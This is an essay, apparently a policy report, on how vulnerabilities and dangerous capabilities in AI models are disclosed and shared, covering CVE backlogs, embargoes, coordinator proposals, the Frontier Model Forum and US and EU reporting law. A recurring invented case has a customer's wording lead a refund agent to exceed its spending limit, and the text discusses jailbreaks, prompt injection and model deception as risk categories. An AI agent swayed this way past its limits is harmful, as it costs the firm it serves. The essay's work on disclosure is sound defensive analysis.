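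Greg Dahlman, a developer, made a different objection to abandoning embargoes for AI-found bugs. People had worried that anyone who used a language model to work on an embargoed flaw might leak it to the model's other users. Dahlman replied that training a model takes far longer than the 14-day maximum embargo, so the details would be public before a new model could learn them. This addresses leaks through training, but not the risk that separate researchers will find the same flaw.

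### More entries than anyone can check

The databases have struggled as well. In June 2026, an association of security teams forecast about 66,000 new CVE entries for the year (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives two counts from mid-November, 97,664 and 100,222, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI, but few entries name the tool that found the flaw, and VulnCheck could credit AI with only 1,061 entries from the first half of the year.

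NIST (2026) announced in April that it would no longer add its own analysis, which it calls enrichment, to every entry in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). It had enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but was still falling behind. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) reports that NIST now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have used, software the federal government uses, and critical software such as browsers and operating systems. The other entries are still public but may have no NIST analysis unless someone requests it by email. This probably hurts defenders more than attackers, because a defender has to check every product it owns, while an attacker needs only one flaw that works.

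Some entries in vulnerability databases describe flaws that do not exist. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that 54 of 55 flaws from a single online code repository were invented by AI but still reached the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). An AI incident database that invites technical reports from the public is likely to receive fabricated ones too.

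The sharp rise in discovered flaws has not so far produced a matching increase in attacks. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency had counted 283 flaws used by attackers by the autumn, up from 245 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's broader catalogue grew by 1,363 over the year, a stable share of about 1.4% of newly recorded flaws. But a stable share of twice as many flaws is still a large increase, and evidence of attacks often takes months to emerge.

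Attackers are also getting faster. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports VulnCheck figures in which the median time from publication to first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. In one case, a honeypot recorded an attempt to exploit flaws an hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the NVD.

### When the flaw is in an AI model

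Coordinated disclosure relies on someone being able to fix the flaw and send the fix to users. Suppose the delivery company reports the refund wording to the model's developer. The developer can train the model to resist that wording, but a slightly different one may still work. Nobody can test every version, so an embargo that lasts until the flaw is fixed might never end.

Project Zero had a milder form of this problem, because it often argued with companies over whether a bug counted as fixed. Its new policy avoids the argument by publishing on a fixed date. A keeper of AI records could do the same and base the date on how long firms need to protect themselves by other means. Firms that run refund agents can install a separate payment check in a few weeks, whether or not the developer fixes the model.

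The same wording may also work on models from other developers, since many train on similar data with similar methods. The delivery company would then have to warn its supplier's competitors, each with its own customers to protect. Software products also share components, but the products that use a component can often be identified from their code. Nobody can tell whether a model shares a weakness without trying the wording on it, so each check reveals the wording to someone else.

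Flaws are especially hard to fix in models with published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer can release a better version but can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Abandoned software has the same problem, as did the owners of the master-key systems that Shevlane and Dafoe describe. Publishing a flaw may still be worthwhile, because firms that run the old model can replace it or add controls around it, but attackers can keep using the information on any unchanged copies.

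Most AI companies have not set up a process that deals with any of this. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies at all. Among the policies that did, acceptance varied widely:

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
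|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions in the input) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but companies seem readiest to accept reports of flaws that threaten their own data and property. Google's policy excludes jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and partly because preventing them fully "may be completely infeasible". The first reason wouldn't apply to the refund case, in which one customer's session cost the company €40,000. Some companies still take reports of excluded flaws through a separate channel for abuse. But if a company refuses a report, the researcher has no agreed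 embargo to respect and may simply publish.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a reporting system for AI flaws. Researchers would submit standard reports and follow agreed rules of conduct, and developers would accept reports of a wider range of flaws and promise not to sue people who followed the rules. A coordination centre would then pass each report to every developer and other organisation that might be affected. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) also recommended legal protection for outside evaluators. The coordination centre would make it easier to warn competitors, but it would also hold unfixed flaws from many developers in one place, and every organisation on its distribution list would be another possible source of a leak.

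### MITRE's two tiers and the Warner bill

MITRE already separates general knowledge about attacks on AI from reports of particular attacks. Its public catalogue, ATLAS, classifies attackers' methods and illustrates them with case studies. In October 2024 MITRE added AI Incident Sharing, through which a group of organisations exchanges anonymised reports of attacks and accidents. Anyone can submit a report, and organisations that submit one can be considered for membership. This gives companies an incentive to report, which a public archive can't offer, but it also leaves out researchers who have no incidents to contribute.

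In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would create a national AI incident database. Warner announced the bill in July 2026, and PolicyRisk's tracking page, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, lists it as introduced. Within a year of the bill's passage, NIST would have to set up a voluntary system for companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers to report AI incidents, and a public database of the incidents it selected. NIST would remove the names of those affected unless they agreed to be named. The reports themselves would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public would see only NIST's version.

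The bill's definitions are broad. A safety incident is an event that "materially increases" the risk of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment, which would include many near misses. Security vulnerabilities include attacks that get around a model's safety mechanisms, so jailbreaks that most companies exclude from their own programmes would count.

The bill would require NIST to consult the developer or provider of a system before publishing a safety incident. It has no matching requirement for security incidents, where a developer most needs time to respond before attackers read the entry. This may be a drafting oversight. The database provisions also set no embargo period and create no tier for outside researchers, who would see only the public entries.

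Other provisions would give NIST 180 days to plan a reform of the NVD and to start bringing AI vulnerabilities into it, with separate procedures for any that don't fit. The cybersecurity agency would do similar work on the CVE system. Agencies would also review whether AI flaws fit the process the US government uses to decide whether to tell a company about a flaw or keep it secret for its own use.

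The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A developer that failed to do so could be fined $100,000 or more a day, but one that failed to report an incident would face no penalty.

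## A proposed clearinghouse for dangerous-capability reports

Vulnerability databases cover software that people already use, but an AI developer can discover a dangerous capability in a model months before anyone outside the company can use it. A warning would help defenders most during that period. In June 2024, Joe O'Brien and five colleagues proposed a system for getting such warnings to defenders. Their paper, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, draws on interviews with 66 experts and adapts the software practice of telling the people who can fix a flaw about it first.

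### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

The finder is whoever first notices a dangerous capability. This may be the developer's own test team, a contractor that tests models for AI companies (such as METR), an independent researcher or a government laboratory. The finder reports to a coordinator, which acts as the clearinghouse and passes the important reports to defenders. Defenders are those who can reduce the danger, including government agencies, AI developers, cloud providers and companies that make DNA to order.

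O'Brien and colleagues want each report to identify the developer and the model, mark how sensitive the information is, and give the results of every dangerous-capability test and the developer's plans for dealing with them. The report would also state how much computing power was used to train the model and where the computers are, but it would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which a thief could use to build a competing system. The testers' names and the details of response plans need not go beyond the coordinator or the agency leading the response.

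The coordinator's staff would first check that the finder had chosen the right category, since a mislabelled biology result could end up with the wrong agency. They would then judge the report's urgency, using a scheme modelled on the one that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses for software flaws. CISA's scheme assigns each flaw an action, such as "track" or "act", instead of a score out of ten. Officials would have to agree on what each level of danger means, because one might take "high" to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand. Trusted testers could sign their reports electronically to move them up the queue.

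Each report would go to a standing working group for its type of risk. The health department would probably lead the group on biological weapons and CISA the one on cyberattacks, while the coordinator would handle risks that no agency is responsible for, such as models acting on their own. The President and the National Security Council would hear about threats that could kill hundreds of people or more. The coordinator could send a report to a whole group, perhaps through a mailing list. This would be quick, but a message to the draft biology group could reach 17 bodies, counting the lead department, 11 other members and up to five that would join every group.

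In O'Brien and colleagues' proposal, the public is informed last, with no deadline. Without a deadline like those software researchers set, a developer or an agency could withhold a capability report indefinitely.

### Two invented cases

O'Brien and colleagues work through two scenarios. In one, a model turns out to be much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting flaws in the software that runs critical infrastructure. In the other, a new version of a biological design tool could help someone develop a weapon.

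| Stage | Cyber capability | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|
| First to know | The developer, partway through training | Academic researchers testing the tool before release |
| Next to know | The coordinator | The developer, then the coordinator; the researchers can go straight to the coordinator if the developer stays silent |
| Confirms the finding | CISA, which alerts the National Security Council | The lead department, using a government laboratory |
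| Acts on it | Infrastructure agencies and the developer, who use the model to find flaws that need patching | Agencies, researchers and DNA suppliers, who improve the checks on orders |

In the cyber scenario, a hostile state builds a similar model a year later and attacks US infrastructure, but it achieves very little because defenders have already fixed the major flaws. O'Brien and colleagues invented this outcome, so it isn't evidence that the system would work. The scenario is still useful for thinking about tiers because most defenders in it need very little of the report. For example, a water company can install a patch without knowing which model found the flaw.

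The biology case is harder. The scenario assumes that many others could build a similar tool within six to 12 months and might release it openly. Better checks on DNA orders would need research first, and new vaccines would probably take even longer. Agencies might also ask the developer to limit the tool to people with an institutional affiliation and a good reason to use it. This could work for the new version, which hasn't been released. But the paper's summary describes the tool as open-source, and nobody could withdraw the earlier versions.

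### Why put the coordinator in government?

O'Brien and colleagues identified four gaps in the US arrangements of 2024:

- Evaluation: experts doubted that existing tests would catch the worst risks, and a test designed for one company's model might not work on another's.
- Reporting: companies feared leaks and bad publicity, employees had no whistleblower protection, and a tester whose model revealed nuclear secrets might even face prosecution.
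- Coordination: no government body had both the task of distributing these reports and the resources to do it.
- Defence: no agency clearly owned newer risks such as deception by models.

The proposal calls for Congress to fund government testing, but it isn't meant to close the evaluation gap. If the tests are poor, the coordinator will distribute false alarms and miss real dangers.

A government coordinator appealed to O'Brien and colleagues mainly because the reports bear on national security and need strong protection. Finders would send their reports to one address, and companies would deal with one office and one form. Precedents include the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network at the US Treasury. The paper considers placing the office in the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the US AI Safety Institute, CISA or the Department of Energy, but doesn't choose among them.

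A non-governmental coordinator could start work without a new law and might hire more easily, since its staff might not need security clearances. O'Brien and colleagues were less keen on an industry information-sharing centre of the kind now planned for AI, because a team that handled all kinds of AI risk might be slow to notice an urgent report.

### What the 2025 revocation removed

Parts of the plan relied on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The most important loss was the requirement, imposed under the Defense Production Act, that developers send certain test results to the export-control bureau. O'Brien and colleagues already doubted that the Act was a sound legal basis for this, since the government had previously used the relevant section only for limited surveys of the defence industry. They wanted Congress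 to pass a stronger requirement but had listed the order as a fallback.

The revocation also ended the order's instructions to NIST, the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security to develop tests or assess weapons risks, and removed the official definition of dual-use models that the proposal used. Congress can still create a coordinator, and companies can still report voluntarily. But in the biology scenario, the developer's duty to report came from either the order or a future law. Without either, the researchers would have to report to the government themselves or rely on the developer to do so voluntarily.

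Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register in June 2026, is the nearest thing to a successor, but it covers only cyber capabilities. Developers may ask the government whether a model's cyber abilities are strong enough to make it a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests. Developers may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The process is voluntary, and the order does not provide for reports from independent researchers.

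The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported its launch in July under the name Gold Eagle. It handles flaws that AI finds in software, not reports about what a model can do. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates and discloses the flaws through a platform that CISA already used. The White House declined to name the companies taking part. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but expected Gold Eagle to give some help in deciding which flaws to fix first.

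### Three other designs

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose sharing different information with different readers. Government agencies would receive everything, including how a developer is training its next model. Competing developers and independent experts would receive test results, incident reports and descriptions of safety measures. A developer would have to contribute reports to receive any. Reports to competitors and experts could omit the company's name, though Kolt and colleagues admit readers might recognise a company from the tests it ran.

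These tiers protect trade secrets better than hazardous information. Training methods would go only to the government, but evidence that a model can help with biological weapons would also go to competitors and outside experts. One reason to tell competitors is that their own models may have the same ability. Kolt and colleagues also let a developer send its most dangerous findings to only some agencies. Even so, someone worried mainly about misuse would probably restrict the weapons evidence more tightly than the training methods. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of the other nine authors were based. O'Brien and colleagues would not collect training methods at all.

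*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary federal hub, probably at NIST, for reports of AI incidents and hazards of almost any kind, from discrimination to help with weapons. Anyone could submit a report and choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. The government would see sensitive technical details, while the public would see a less detailed version. Contributors might get data earlier or in more detail than the public. A contributor could withhold its own report from other contributors, but it would lose this advantage unless it shared a redacted, anonymous copy with them.

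In a later memo, *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto argued that creating the hub by law would allow strict confidentiality guarantees and give people confidence that it would last. The cost estimate of $10–25 million a year is rough. Croxton and colleagues base its upper end on a mandatory cyber-reporting programme that received $73.9 million in 2024.

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, July 2026) calls for an AI Threat Fusion Center that would give priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Companies would send it reports of suspicious users, and intelligence agencies would tell companies how real adversaries are trying to obtain and use dangerous capabilities. Without that intelligence, a developer can test whether a model knows a lot of biology but may struggle to tell which abilities a hostile state lacks. Both sides would need staff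 with high-level clearances and computers approved for classified work, which would presumably shut out most academic researchers. Intelligence agencies could also receive information about users' activity, so the civil liberty protections Hersman asks for would need to be detailed.

| Design | Main contents | Who sees most | Who else sees something |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Dangerous capabilities | Coordinator and lead agencies | Other defenders, as needed |
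| Kolt and colleagues | Training, risks and safety measures | Government agencies | Contributing developers and chosen experts |
| Croxton and colleagues | Incidents and hazards of all kinds | Government agencies | Contributors, then the public |
| Hersman | Suspicious use and classified intelligence | Cleared staff in government and companies | Nobody specified |

### Does early notice give defenders useful time?

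O'Brien and colleagues argue that private warnings can help only if adversaries don't yet know that the capability exists or can't get hold of a model that has it.

Anthropic's Mythos model is an example of the second condition. In spring 2026 the company judged Mythos's cyber abilities too dangerous for a general release and gave selected defenders controlled access through a collaboration called Project Glasswing. Defenders could use Mythos to look for flaws, while attackers could only read about it. It is hard to say how much this helped, because there is no record of the attacks that patching prevented.

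A head start like this lasts only until another developer catches up. By July 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had released models able to find vulnerabilities at scale, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. Keeping one company's finding private may therefore give defenders months, but probably not years.

The 2026 order allows less than that. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* notes that earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days of access, which the final version cut to 30. A month may be enough to test a model and fix the worst flaws in a few common programs, but not to get the patches into every rural hospital and local utility. Other trusted partners receive the model only after the 30 days, so a bank on the partner list could spend that time waiting. A longer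 government review would help the bank only if officials shared their findings during the review.

I think the case for early notice is reasonably strong for cyber capabilities, where the model that creates the danger can also find the flaws to fix. It is weaker for biology, where a few months' warning might help tighten access and checks on orders but would rarely be enough to develop a vaccine. For deception or autonomy, it isn't clear what an outside agency would do with the time. Several of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed also wanted continuous monitoring, because a capability may grow through many small improvements, none of which seems worth reporting.

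Early notice also depends on whether developers are willing to give it. According to Hersman, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and a safeguarded version called Fable on 12 June 2026, over what the company described as a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman blames the lack of agreed procedures and shared facts. Other developers may conclude that reporting a dangerous capability invites government intervention, and under a voluntary scheme they could delay their reports. A legal duty to report might not solve this, because having to disclose test results could discourage companies from testing rigorously, as Kolt and colleagues warn.

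### Would one coordinator become a bottleneck and a target?

O'Brien and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies. They budget $8 million a year for the office, including $6 million for 15 staff. A thousand reports a year is about four per working day, which 15 people could probably sort but not investigate in depth. The number of reports could rise quickly if the definition of a reportable capability stayed vague.

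The proposal reduces the danger of delay by keeping other channels open. A company that finds something alarming could still call a contact at the health department. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each receive the reports in their own field. No single office could then delay every report, and a thief who broke into one agency would get only some of them. But every agency would need its own experts and secure systems, and an independent researcher might not know which agency to contact.

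Theft is the more serious worry, since intruders have broken into restricted databases before. Leaving out training methods would help, but anyone who stole the coordinator's files would still learn which models had the most dangerous abilities and where the computers that trained them were. Security also depends on the rules for passing reports on, for which O'Brien and colleagues mention options ranging from a legally protected status for infrastructure information to the Traffic Light Protocol. The protocol would be weak protection for a message sent to 17 bodies.

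They also say that the coordinator should collect only the minimum it needs to sort a report. It probably doesn't need the full test results or the location of the computers. It could record the type of risk, its urgency and a contact, and the developer could show the evidence directly to the agency that has to check it. Anyone who stole the coordinator's files would then learn much less, but its staff would have to take the finder's word for how serious the danger was.

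## Sharing among developers through the Frontier Model Forum

Six of the largest AI developers can already warn one another about dangerous flaws and capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, without a government coordinator. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, which only members can read.

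### What the agreement covers

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

| Category | What it includes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Anything that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, hostile inputs, tampering with training data |
| Threats | Attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission | Possible attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
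| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; acting autonomously |

The agreement is meant for serious risks to national security and public safety. The refund wording might qualify, because wording that makes a model ignore a spending limit could also make it ignore more important safeguards. The €40,000 loss alone would not qualify, and neither would most entries in the public archives, such as errors in legal filings.

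Members accept limits on how they use the information, as well as the Traffic Light Protocol's limits on whom they may tell. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and conducting safety research. A member may, for example, use a shared jailbreak to generate examples that train its own model to resist that jailbreak.

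The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential and protect members' intellectual property. But it has not published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell how long a member must keep a report secret, whether the member may share it with a contractor, or what happens if the member breaks the rules. An online commenter likewise couldn't find out how the agreement would be enforced, "if at all" (*The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*).

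### What outsiders can check

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, questions that could come from a legitimate biologist or someone planning an attack. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

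Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, said in written testimony to a US House subcommittee in June that the Forum had successfully established its sharing mechanism (*The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole, 2026). The testimony contained no new evidence of results. None of these statements includes how many reports members have exchanged, how quickly they sent them or which flaws they fixed as a result.

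The best outside evidence of this sharing concerns distillation, training one model on another's answers. Unauthorized distillation can cheaply copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to help one another detect such copying. OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

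This shows that the channel is in use, but distillation is an easy case for sharing. US officials have estimated that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an unnamed source in the article. Each company therefore gains from its rivals' warnings, and it loses little reputation by admitting that somebody copied its model. A company may be much less willing to share a failure that makes it look careless.

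The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear". The same problem affects earlier promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which was to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, searched the companies' public documents for evidence that they had kept these commitments:

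| Test | Companies that passed |
|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Shares information with governments | 2 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum or other mechanism for sharing | 16 of 16 |
| Belongs to one that shares information about risks | 7 of 16 |

The perfect score on the third test means very little, because all 16 companies passed by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and it wasn't clear that members shared information about risks there. The low scores are also hard to interpret, since a company that shared a lot in private but published nothing about it would fail.

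Across all the commitments, Forum members averaged 74% and the other companies 41%. Companies that already took safety more seriously may have been more likely to join, so this gap doesn't show that membership improved behaviour. The audit also used evidence only up to December 2024, three months before the Forum's agreement.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on what they have done to keep such commitments, perhaps six months after making them. The Forum could do this without exposing any jailbreaks by publishing the number of reports in each category, the typical delay before members received them, and how many led to a change. The aviation system ASIAS already releases general findings while keeping each airline's data private.

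### Benefits and limits of a members-only group

If one member discovers that the refund wording gets past its model's safeguards, it can send the exact wording and the logs to the other five the same day. They can then test their own models before the public hears about it. The member would have to leave the wording out of a public archive, but here it reaches only five other companies, all with their own security teams.

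The online commenter suggests that a company's lawyers and press officers would also be more willing to let employees share sensitive safety research with other developers than publish it, because sharing carries less risk of bad publicity.

Companies in a small group are also less tempted to stay silent. In the earlier example of 21 firms, each did best by keeping its failures to itself. But if one of six companies whose specialists deal with one another regularly never contributed, the others would probably notice. Still, the agreement is voluntary, and the Forum has not announced any duty to contribute like the one Kolt and colleagues proposed.

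Several developers with powerful models are not members of the group. One is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares data on incidents or model failures with others in the industry. Chinese developers, most of whose models have open weights, are not members either. Nvidia and the start-up Reflection, which offer open models in the United States, are outside the group as well, although Meta, which has also released open models, is a member.

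Some of these exclusions are deliberate, because members could hardly use the channel to catch companies that copy their models if those companies could read it. But people who use the excluded companies' models may be exposed to the same flaws.

Academics can't see the shared records either. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to one member might help all six, but can't find out whether the members already knew about it. The delivery company in the refund case would have to rely on its supplier to pass on a warning.

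Most regulators see only what companies choose or are obliged to tell them. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing information with other developers should not trigger a duty to report it to the government, because companies would then share less. It also considers voluntary channels better than mandatory reporting for near misses. Both positions are reasonable, but together they mean that five competitors could know about a serious flaw, or a long series of near misses, before any regulator does.

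In February the Frontier Model Forum announced plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. It also wants to give the wider safety field some tools that are too sensitive to publish. That would add a second tier of access, for people who could use the tools without seeing the reports behind them.

### Competition law

Competition law makes rivals cautious about sharing information, even for safety. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and exchanging commercial secrets can help competitors make such agreements. A report on a dangerous capability may reveal how strong an unreleased model is. If it also reveals that the developer expects to spend six months on safeguards, rivals could relax their own schedules. That might be good for safety, but customers would wait longer for better products,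 and a court might see the exchange as part of an agreement to slow down.

The Forum tries to avoid this by narrowly limiting what members can share and how they can use it. Members' lawyers and technical experts spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections before the companies signed. The rules can forbid a safety team from passing a rival's report to the product team, but the people who read the report will still know how capable the rival's model is.

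The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 largely exempts companies from antitrust claims when they exchange technical information about cyber threats. It probably wouldn't cover a finding about biological weapons, and whether it covers jailbreaks is less clear.

Meserole asked in his testimony for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. He also asked when information that companies voluntarily give the government could become public. His requests suggest that legal doubts remained more than a year after the agreement, but he didn't say whether those doubts had stopped members from sharing anything.

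### The planned government centre

Companies in many sectors, such as finance and healthcare, exchange warnings about threats through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 ordered one for AI, called the AI-ISAC. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first devoted to a technology instead of a sector, because threats involving AI affect every sector. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber office.

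The Forum's members are developers, but the AI-ISAC is meant to spread warnings across critical infrastructure. For example, a developer that noticed criminals using its model against water companies could report it to the AI-ISAC, which could then alert water companies across the country.

The government already had a more modest arrangement for voluntary sharing, a 33-page playbook that the cybersecurity agency CISA published in January 2025. CISA developed it with about 150 AI specialists and tested it in two simulated incidents. According to Smith (2025), in *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community*, the playbook includes a checklist for describing an incident, how it was detected, and which systems and users it affected. Companies can email this information to the agency, but the playbook didn't create a dedicated institution.

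In February 2026, seven months after the Action Plan, the AI-ISAC was still only a proposal. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called it "a pre-decisional memo" and had no launch date. He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies had already built and to design it well enough that industry wouldn't later create a parallel group. EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) had already announced a private "AI-ISAC", run from Florida by an association of information-sharing organisations.

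Other federal bodies have since taken on parts of the work. Reuters reported that Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI, includes developers of open-source models, so it reaches some companies that the Forum does not. In November 2026, President Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents. CISA is not on the task force, and Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported experts' concern that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

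### The dispute over legal protection

Infrastructure companies want assurance that what they share won't be used against them by regulators or courts. For years they discussed threats with officials through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, created in 2006. In July 2026 CISA set up a replacement called ANCHOR-CI. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes it as a framework with four types of council and an initial two-year term.

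The new charter omits the old council's liability protections. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* quotes its security chief, Errol Weiss, as saying that industry leaders relied on those protections to speak candidly about vulnerabilities. Months earlier, the think tank FDD (2026) had asked the government to explain how the two bodies' protections would compare.

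The 2015 law offers some protection, but Congress has been renewing it for only short periods. As of November 2026, it was due to expire in December, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. CNAS (2026), another think tank, points out that the Action Plan's sharing proposals rely heavily on the kind of voluntary cooperation this law makes possible. A company could reasonably hesitate to join a permanent exchange whose legal basis might expire within weeks.

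Officials appear to accept at least part of the complaint, because the task force also discussed ways for infrastructure companies to report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. But overly broad legal protection could prevent people harmed by an AI system from using evidence of what the company knew. A narrower rule could protect what a company tells the group while leaving its original logs available to courts and regulators.

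### Tiers within a larger body

*AI Security Priorities* draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked information sharing second in importance among the field's security needs and sixth in cost-effectiveness. It recommends a dedicated body, such as an AI-ISAC, with access tiers, enforceable handling rules and limits on use. Some contributors disclosed that they work for companies that could profit from the paper's recommendations. Those companies sell testing and monitoring, so the conflict of interest is weaker for the information-sharing proposal.

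The Forum can manage with one tier because it has six members with similar needs. An AI-ISAC might serve hundreds of organisations that need different parts of the same record. In the refund case, other developers would need the wording to test their models, while a bank would mainly need to know to install a separate payment check. Sending the wording to every bank would create many more opportunities for leaks while adding little protection. The agenda suggests removing or combining sensitive details before sharing them more widely, but leaves the design of the tiers to further research.

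The agenda also differs from Meserole on where to begin. He would strengthen existing channels, arguing that building on trusted relationships is faster than creating new institutions. The agenda acknowledges the Forum's work but finds gaps in its membership, its depth on security and its day-to-day sharing. Meserole is probably right about speed, although he runs one of the channels he wants to strengthen. Expanding the Forum would let its members keep using legal and technical arrangements they already trust, but banks and hospitals would then depend on a body created by the companies whose failures they need to hear about.

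## Incident reports required by law in Europe and the United States

Members of the Frontier Model Forum choose what to share with one another, but the European Union and three US states require some incident reports by law. Under these laws, the reports go to a handful of government offices, and rival developers, outside researchers and the public have no right to read them in full.

### What EU developers document before anything goes wrong

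The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts some information by reader before any incident happens. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model prepares separate material for three groups:

- Regulators, meaning the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models) and national authorities, can ask how the developer trained and tested the model, how it performed, and how much computing power and energy the training took.
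- Downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model, get a description of its capabilities and limits, its permitted uses and the technical details they need to integrate it.
- The public gets a summary of the content used for training.

The public summary exists largely so that copyright holders can find out whether a developer used their work, and it doesn't cover how the model fails. Regulators get the most information, but only on request. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare the first two sets unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

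The delivery company in the refund case would be a downstream provider. Its supplier would have to give it a good understanding of the model's limits, but the Act's list of minimum contents for downstream providers doesn't include test results, and the supplier may protect its trade secrets. The company might therefore learn that customers can sometimes persuade the model to ignore its instructions, which is enough to justify installing a payment check, without learning which wording works.

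The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its documentation form marks each item with the readers it is meant for, which makes it a working example of field-level restriction. For instance, figures for training compute and energy go only to regulators. A downstream provider that asks for more information should normally get it within 14 days.

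Signatories with the most powerful models also send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model's risks. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out details that would weaken a safeguard or expose commercial secrets. When the Code appeared, Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Developers that don't sign the Code must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way.

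### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

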